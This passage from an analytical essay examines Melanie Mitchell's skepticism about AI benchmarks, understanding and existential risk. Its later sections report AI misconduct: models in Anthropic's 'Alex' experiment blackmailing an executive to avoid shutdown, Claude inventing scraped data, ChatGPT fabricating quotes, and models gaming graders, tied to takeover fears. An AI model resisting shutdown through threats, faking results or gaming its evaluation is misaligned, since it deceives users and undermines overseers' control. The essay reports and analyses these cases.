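The two ways may overlap, since a network could become good at prediction by building a compact model of causes. Mitchell and Krakauer leave this possibility open. A bigger difficulty is that their survey offers no definition of understanding and no way to test for it, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out. Without a definition or a test, both sides can keep their positions whatever the machines do.

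Mitchell has since moved toward a view that is easier to test. In July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that a philosopher visiting her institute had listed 25 types of understanding, and that she doubted there was a single real one. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it, so it understands along one dimension and not another. Deep understanding might mean understanding along many dimensions. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) also propose that LLMs build their own form of understanding from text. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Krakauer and Christopher Kempes write about human understanding instead. They argue that scientists would still have plenty to do if machines solved all the useful problems, because science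 also aims to understand, which could be true whether or not the machines understand anything.

### What a score can hide

Mitchell's simplest reason for distrusting benchmarks is contamination. A model's training data may have included the test questions or similar ones. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) cites critics who found that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones.

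Shortcuts are harder to notice. One system that picked out malignant skin tumors relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler. BERT, an early LLM, came close to human scores at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. But words such as "not" helped give away the right answer, and when researchers removed the pattern, BERT did little better than chance.

Mitchell also thinks that most benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the general ability they are supposed to measure. A bar exam may work well enough for law graduates, because a person who can answer the questions has usually learned much else that a lawyer needs. But this depends on how people learn, and it may not hold for a machine with a vast memory for text. The general factor in LLM scores doesn't remove this doubt, because it shows only that scores on one test predict scores on others,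 and Mitchell wants scores to predict what a model does outside tests.

Mitchell's favorite warning is the story of Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. He could do it when his trainer was away, and investigators in an official study concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping.

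Pfungst's changes were control experiments. Each removed something a rival explanation depended on without changing the arithmetic. If Hans had been adding, hiding the questioner's face would have made no difference. Mitchell gives a modern equivalent. An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams.

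She thinks AI researchers rarely do this, partly because computer scientists, herself included, never had to study experimental method. In a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, she offered them six principles from the study of babies and animals. She said researchers should watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines, question every hypothesis and run controls for alternative explanations, vary the test items, find out how a system gets its answers, distinguish performance from competence, and study failures instead of hiding them. She describes the talk in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

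The advice about competence also applies when a machine fails a test, because it may have the ability and fail for some other reason. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

### Analogies in a strange alphabet

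In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. Lewis and Mitchell repeated three of the tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), with changes that shouldn't matter to anyone who understood the underlying idea.

One test used letter-string puzzles like those solved by Copycat, the program Mitchell developed for her doctorate. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, supplied the new order, and posed the same kind of puzzle. In other versions, they replaced the letters with symbols. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 problems. On the simplest problems, averaged over the normal and altered alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 got 49, GPT-4 got 45 and GPT-3.5 got 35. People did about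 as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the models' scores fell sharply. The gap was narrower on the hardest problems, where people got 26 percent right and GPT-4 got about 20.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this study. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to work out each letter's position in a list, and that LLMs were known to be bad at counting. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It did about as well as people on 120 problems, and when its answer was right, it usually explained the rule correctly.

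This objection to Mitchell relies on her own distinction between performance and competence. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, but that is easier than keeping track of several letters while working out a rule. Webb and colleagues have the better explanation of the letter-string results.

Lewis and Mitchell's result with number grids is harder to dismiss. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of digits that followed a pattern, with the last cell left blank. GPT-4 answered 81 percent correctly, compared with 72 percent for people. When the blank could be in any cell, GPT-4 fell to 48 percent, while people scored 77 percent. Trouble finding the blank probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4 located it in all nine trials that tested this. Replacing the digits with symbols, by contrast, made little difference to GPT-4's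 performance.

All the GPT models in this exchange date from early 2024 or before, and Lewis and Mitchell tested none trained specifically to reason. Their results show that GPT-4 relied on a familiar layout, but later models may not.

### Right grids and the rules behind them

Mitchell's group did test reasoning models on another kind of puzzle. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), meant as a fair comparison of general intelligence in people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85 percent of a secret set, and the best entry solved about 54 percent. Soon afterward a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on a similar set, at an estimated cost of nearly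 $5,000 per puzzle. People average 64 percent on a somewhat easier set.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, examined whether AI models had found the ideas that the puzzles were about. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked three models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the solution grid. Members of the team then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

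The models received each puzzle grid as an array of numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by color number, and removed the first two. The color numbers were supposed to be arbitrary, but Gemini had found a pattern in them that happened to fit.

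The table gives the main results in percent, for models that could also use programming tools.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grid, puzzle given as numbers | 76 | 55 | 60 | not tested |
| Right grid, puzzle given as images | 29 | 7 | 6 | 73 |
| Intended rule, among right grids | 73 | 80 | 72 | 91 |
| Intended rule, all puzzles given as images | 40 | 14 | 24 | not recorded |

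Mitchell usually quotes the third row, which compares models working from numbers with people working from images, as roughly 70 percent against 90. It suggests that a correct grid is better evidence that a person has grasped the intended idea than that a model has. But in the last row, where the models were given images, all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, so their scores understated what they had grasped.

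The gap between 70 and 90 is less certain than it sounds. The figure for people leaves out the 19 percent of their rules that the team couldn't classify. If all of those were bad rules, people would drop to 74 percent, about level with the models. That assumption is surely too harsh, but the true figure could be well below 91. People also never saw the color codes, so the codes couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues concede this, but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike abstraction.

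The models are also old by now. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 solved only 25 percent of ConceptARC. Two years later, o3 solved three times as much. The best models now roughly match the average person on abstract puzzles, so how they solve them is a more interesting question than whether they can.

### When an unhumanlike method is good enough

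An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad, but it matters where the rule stops working. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as incorrect, and they accept that an unhumanlike method is sometimes preferable, for example in finding new patterns in proteins.

Two of the unintended rules the team found differ in how well they would work on changed puzzles. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the one at the bottom of the pile. It chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule fit the puzzle's examples but would fail if a sparse shape lay on top. In a puzzle about containment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether a cell touched a black area that ran to the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended too, but it is close to how a mathematician would define "outside", and it should still work after most changes to the puzzle.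 A count of unintended rules therefore includes both fragile methods and sound ones.

Changing the puzzles and seeing what happens is more informative. Beger and colleagues did this with a later model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten color numbers with symbols such as ! and &. On the original ARC, its score fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 in another, though it still solved most of the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23 percent to between 13 and 17. Symbols may be harder for a model to read than digits, and the team calls the experiment preliminary. But the choice of symbols would hardly matter to a person who had found the rule, so the original scores probably overstated how well the model's ability would carry over to puzzles in a different form.

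Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of generalization in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten grids to solve. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't describe the strongest commercial systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

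Mondorf and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the models apply rules inconsistently, but the 23 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1 percent of the puzzles, so it must often have found a rule that worked throughout. Somebody who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60 percent of the time. The study didn't test people, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been.

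It did look inside the models, as Mitchell recommends. The researchers recorded the model's internal state after it had read each puzzle's examples, then compared the states for different puzzles. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle requiring the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, than to that of a puzzle requiring a different one 73 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. The figure was still 72 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This is some evidence that LLMs have the concepts Mitchell and Krakauer thought they lacked. But the states were grouped more by operation than by ideas like "inside and outside", and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything.

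Clever Hans answered reliably only when the questioner knew the answer, so his method was useless for finding out anything new. The AI proofs of 2026 pass Pfungst's test, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. A proof that survives checking is correct however the machine found it, so evidence that its method was unlike a human's doesn't count against the proof. That evidence matters more when answers can't be checked this way and people have to guess from past successes whether the next one will be right.

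### Tests and jobs

Mitchell also objects to predicting the future of work from benchmarks. She told Quanta Magazine that it is almost a fallacy to conclude from AI models' high scores on the bar exam that lawyers should fear for their jobs, because a job is not just one independent task after another. Her example is radiology. As she recalls it, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, because AI would take all the jobs within five years. Ten years later, she said, there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI can beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans.

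The forecast was wrong, but the shortage has several possible explanations. Mitchell wondered whether Hinton had scared students away. Cheaper readings could also lead doctors to order more scans, and hospitals may want a person to take responsibility for a diagnosis. None of these explanations would show that the job requires something a machine can't do.

The radiology example is also weaker for LLMs than for the systems Hinton had in mind. A program that only reads scans can't do most of a radiologist's other work, while an LLM can also draft the report and answer another doctor's questions about it. Zhu's benchmarks of paid work don't resolve Mitchell's objection, because they are also sets of well-defined tasks. But even when a job is more than a set of tasks, far fewer people may be needed to do it if, for example, one radiologist with good software can do the work of several.

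## Does her argument weaken the case that AI threatens human survival?

Mitchell objects even more strongly to forecasts that AI will wipe people out. The best-known version of the danger comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It finds ingenious ways to make them and uses up all the Earth's resources. Stuart Russell's example is a climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Both machines do harm without malice, because their goals leave out something people care about and they are clever enough to achieve those goals.

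The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a machine wouldn't give up a stupid goal just because it had become clever. But the thesis is only that such combinations are possible. To predict disaster, one must also assume that people will fail to give the machine the goal they intended, that it will seek power, and that they won't be able to stop it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, explained to the Canadian news site The Hub (2023) why a machine might seek power. A machine can't achieve much unless it survives, so self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, and surviving may require it to control its surroundings, including people.

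### Brilliant machines without common sense

Russell used the climate example in the *New York Times* in October 2019, and Mitchell replied there later that month. She argued that people who fear superintelligence imagine a machine with the flexibility of a human mind and the speed and precision of a computer, but without the common sense to see that nobody wanted to fix the climate by killing everyone. She didn't think speculation about such a machine should guide policy. In 2021 she included this argument in the fourth fallacy she described, reasoning that common sense may be inseparable from the rest of intelligence.

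In her 2024 *Science* essay, Mitchell added that people don't spend their lives optimizing a fixed goal. Their goals come from innate needs and their society, and greater intelligence gives them more insight into others' intentions and the effects of their own actions. She also quoted Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI and finds it laughable that taking over the universe would be a useful step toward almost any human goal. Grace asks why AI's goals should be different. One answer is that the idea is laughable for a person partly because no person could do it, whereas rulers with large armies have quite often tried to take over their neighbors.

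Mitchell's point about common sense has held up well. LLMs are good at working out what people mean, and one that is asked how to reduce carbon dioxide will not normally suggest human extinction. The paperclip machine is a poor guide to how today's systems misread instructions. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a misreading, because the machine could understand exactly what people wanted and not care. Similarly, people know that the sex drive evolved because it leads to children, but they still use contraception.

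Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests that "common sense" covers both factual knowledge, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and moral knowledge, such as that it is bad to murder a friend and take his things. He points out that a high-functioning sociopath can have plenty of factual common sense and know the moral rules without feeling any desire to follow them. So even people can understand what others want without caring about them. When understanding and concern do go together, it may be because humans evolved in groups, which machines did not. Mitchell herself considers AI an alien intelligence, according to Quanta Magazine, and the more alien it is, the less we can infer about its goals from human psychology.

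She could answer that she never claimed to have proved such a machine impossible. Psychology offers no example of pure rationality, so the people who predict it should explain why they expect it. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who is certain of disaster, but it doesn't help much against somebody who thinks the chance is one in ten.

A better answer is that an LLM isn't given a single goal. It learns what people value from the same text it learns facts from, so it might acquire ordinary human concerns along with ordinary human knowledge. Developers don't choose a mind at random from all the conceivable ones, most of which may be indifferent to people. One commenter on Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk...* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) thought the orthogonality thesis was almost certainly true but was "very, very little evidence" either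 way about the danger. That seems right, because the thesis refutes the claim that intelligence alone will make a machine safe but leaves open what training will produce.

### The Munk Debate

Von Wendt was writing about a public debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it.

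In an interview recorded before the debate, Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems are tools with no desires or agency of their own. She thought the only plausible route to extinction was a malicious person using AI, but she didn't believe that would cause extinction either, because society's institutions and technologies give it layers of protection against a sudden shock. Her best example of hype was a report in the *New York Times* that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't even access the web. A person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in. She was right to correct the story, but AI agents can now browse the web and work for long periods without anyone typing for them.

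She also called it "great marketing" for a company to say its AI could destroy humanity. That may be so, but marketing doesn't explain why Bengio, a university professor, was worried, and a claim that helps sell something can still be true. The warnings have continued, and Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in response to several Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create a superintelligence.

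According to von Wendt, who strongly favored the other side, Mitchell said on stage that the fears were ungrounded speculation and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. She expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, and said a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people really want. LeCun took her side on the motion but expected superhuman machines. He compared making them safe to making jet engines safe, a hard engineering problem that people would solve because nobody wants a dangerous product.

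Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email, and it is not known how many people replied. The video gives the result as 61 to 39, but the organizers later corrected this to 64 to 36 and credited Mitchell and LeCun with a gain of 4 points. Rounding could explain the extra point, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent is 3.8 points. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now gives the swing as 3 points. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, which is probably a mistake, because a net swing of 3 points can result from many more people changing their minds in opposite directions. Mitchell and LeCun won under the rules, but nearly two-thirds of those who voted at the end still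 supported the motion.

Byrnes, who also supported the motion, thought the two sides had largely talked past each other. LeCun argued that AI was not a threat because people would deal with the danger, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognize the danger so that they would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread through a city, but the fire chief has to keep thinking about them. All four debaters also kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. On timing, Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He also complained that the debaters drifted from whether the danger was real to what governments should do about it.

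Byrnes had a good reply to Mitchell's point about distraction. He noted that she was assuming the danger is negligible, which was the question under debate. If AI had a better than 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believed, it would deserve attention however serious the other problems were. He also doubted that anyone could be 99 percent sure that a given advance in AI was more than 30 years away. Events have supported him on this. Mitchell expected a long wait in mathematics, but it lasted about three years.

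His last argument is less convincing. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach Earth, and said that people would rightly worry about extinction even without a tested mathematical model of the probability. That is true, but those people could see the fleet, and Mitchell's complaint in 2023 was that nobody had seen anything comparable in AI.

### Machines that improve themselves

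Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to arrive quickly, because an AI as capable as its designers could improve its own software, and the improved version could do so again, even faster. Mitchell questions this in a 2024 essay. People can't easily reengineer their own brains, and she thinks a machine's intelligence might likewise have no easy access to the software it runs on. She adds that people have made themselves more capable collectively, by inventing computers and building schools and libraries.

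She is probably right that an LLM can't inspect itself and see what to fix. But the engineers who build LLMs can't see what to fix by inspecting them either, and they have still made them much better every year. They change the training data, the method or the amount of computing power, and keep whatever works. An AI that could do the engineers' job could improve its successor in the same way, without special insight into itself. It could also experiment on a copy and delete the failures, which a brain surgeon can't do.

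AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of this is already happening. The effect on the pace of research is less clear. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

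These statements may be compatible. AI could be doing a great deal of useful work while something else limits how fast research moves. Suppose that writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 73 percent as long as before, because the experiments run no faster. Also, Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion in an interview, while the October report was based on measurements. For now the evidence supports Mitchell's doubt about a sudden explosion more than it supports her reason for that doubt. The need for computing power and human guidance seems to hold the machines back, and companies are working hard on both. Meanwhile, AI is improving much as she said people do, through better tools and large organizations. This could still take it past human ability, but more slowly.

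### Danger without a single scale

A machine could threaten people without surpassing them at every ability. A virus has no intelligence and can kill millions. An AI would need to be good at the things that give power over others, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons, persuading people and planning, but not at unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. So even if Mitchell is entirely right that intelligence has no single scale, her argument offers little reassurance. If anything, it suggests that a machine with uneven abilities could become dangerous before anyone would call it superintelligent.

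Her argument about common sense also covers only some of the possible dangers. Tegmark described three to The Hub. One is a rogue AI with a bad goal, like the paperclip machine. Another is a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and has an obedient superintelligence to help. In that case, the machine's good grasp of its user's intentions would make things worse. The third is competition, which Tegmark considered the most obvious danger and the least discussed. Even if nobody gives a machine a foolish goal, companies that replace their workers with AI outcompete those that don't, and the same then happens to chief executives, generals and governments, until people are no longer in control or needed for anything.

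When the interviewer put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she replied that she saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in everything they do. But competition could take control away from people even if they still did many jobs that carry no authority.

Her argument about resilience is better, at least against the risk of extinction. Killing everyone is far harder than causing a catastrophe, and a machine that tried would have to get past many separate defenses. The argument is weaker against the risk of gradual competition, because institutions that protect people from a sudden shock may not protect them from a change that the institutions themselves are making through a series of sensible decisions.

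### Blackmail and role-play

Since 2025 Mitchell has written more about what chatbots do wrong. Her final column for *Science*, translated into Chinese as *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (Mitchell, 2025), begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program and returned perfectly formatted data, all of it invented. In another example, a writer asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised each one, insisted it had read every word, and quoted lines that weren't in any of them.

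She also discusses an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers told AI models to play "Alex", a system that handled a fictional company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the chief executive planned to replace Alex with a system that had different aims, and that he was having an affair. In nearly all the tests, the models threatened him to avoid being shut down.

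Mitchell doubts that the models wanted to survive. They learn from human writing to produce whatever suits the character they have been given, and science fiction often features AIs that attack people to protect themselves. The researchers had also packed the emails with clues, and stories usually make use of the clues they plant, so a model would tend to use the affair. Mitchell attributes flattery and invented results to a later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers and tend to prefer agreeable and helpful ones. The model learns to give such answers, even when that means faking a task it can't do.

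Anthropic now accepts much of the first explanation. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It changed the training data, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. This is a success for Mitchell's way of thinking, because a better account of the cause led to a remedy. But a perfect score on one well-known test doesn't rule out trouble in situations nobody has thought to test. The Next Web also objects that the executive receives the same threat whether or not the machine is playing a part. A model that can send real emails can do harm even if it is only playing a role.

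Her explanation of the flattery is even harder to reconcile with her older position. Developers wanted honest help but rewarded good ratings, and they got a system that sometimes fakes its work to earn them. This is a small, everyday case of the badly specified goal Russell warned about, and it happened in systems with a good deal of common sense.

Despite her skepticism, Mitchell also agrees with researchers who say that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents. She wants AI to remain under human control, though she expects commercial interests and American politics to get in the way. She kept to that view in September 2025, when she replied to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman in a post titled *Magical Thinking on AI*. Friedman had warned of an approaching superintelligence and urged the United States and China to regulate AI together. According to The Decoder's *Melanie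 Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she answered that training data could explain his examples, such as an AI "teaching itself" a language or chatbots with hidden agendas. She objected to his portrayal of AI as mysterious but still wanted regulation.

By March 2026, when she complained to Riley about talk of scheming machines, Mitchell also worried, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had decades earlier, that people trust AI too much, hand over too much of their thinking to it, and give up control to it "in very harmful ways". She didn't connect this with extinction. But the competition Tegmark describes also begins with people giving up control, so he and Mitchell are closer on this point than they were in Toronto.

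In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), his reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. Mitchell gives a very similar explanation of why chatbots flatter and fake. But the AI Christiano describes has plenty of common sense and uses it to work out what the graders will accept. Mitchell's argument that an intelligent machine would understand what people want therefore doesn't address his concern, because he already assumes that it would. His three-year estimate is still a personal judgment that nobody can check in advance, and faking a data set is very different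 from taking over the world.
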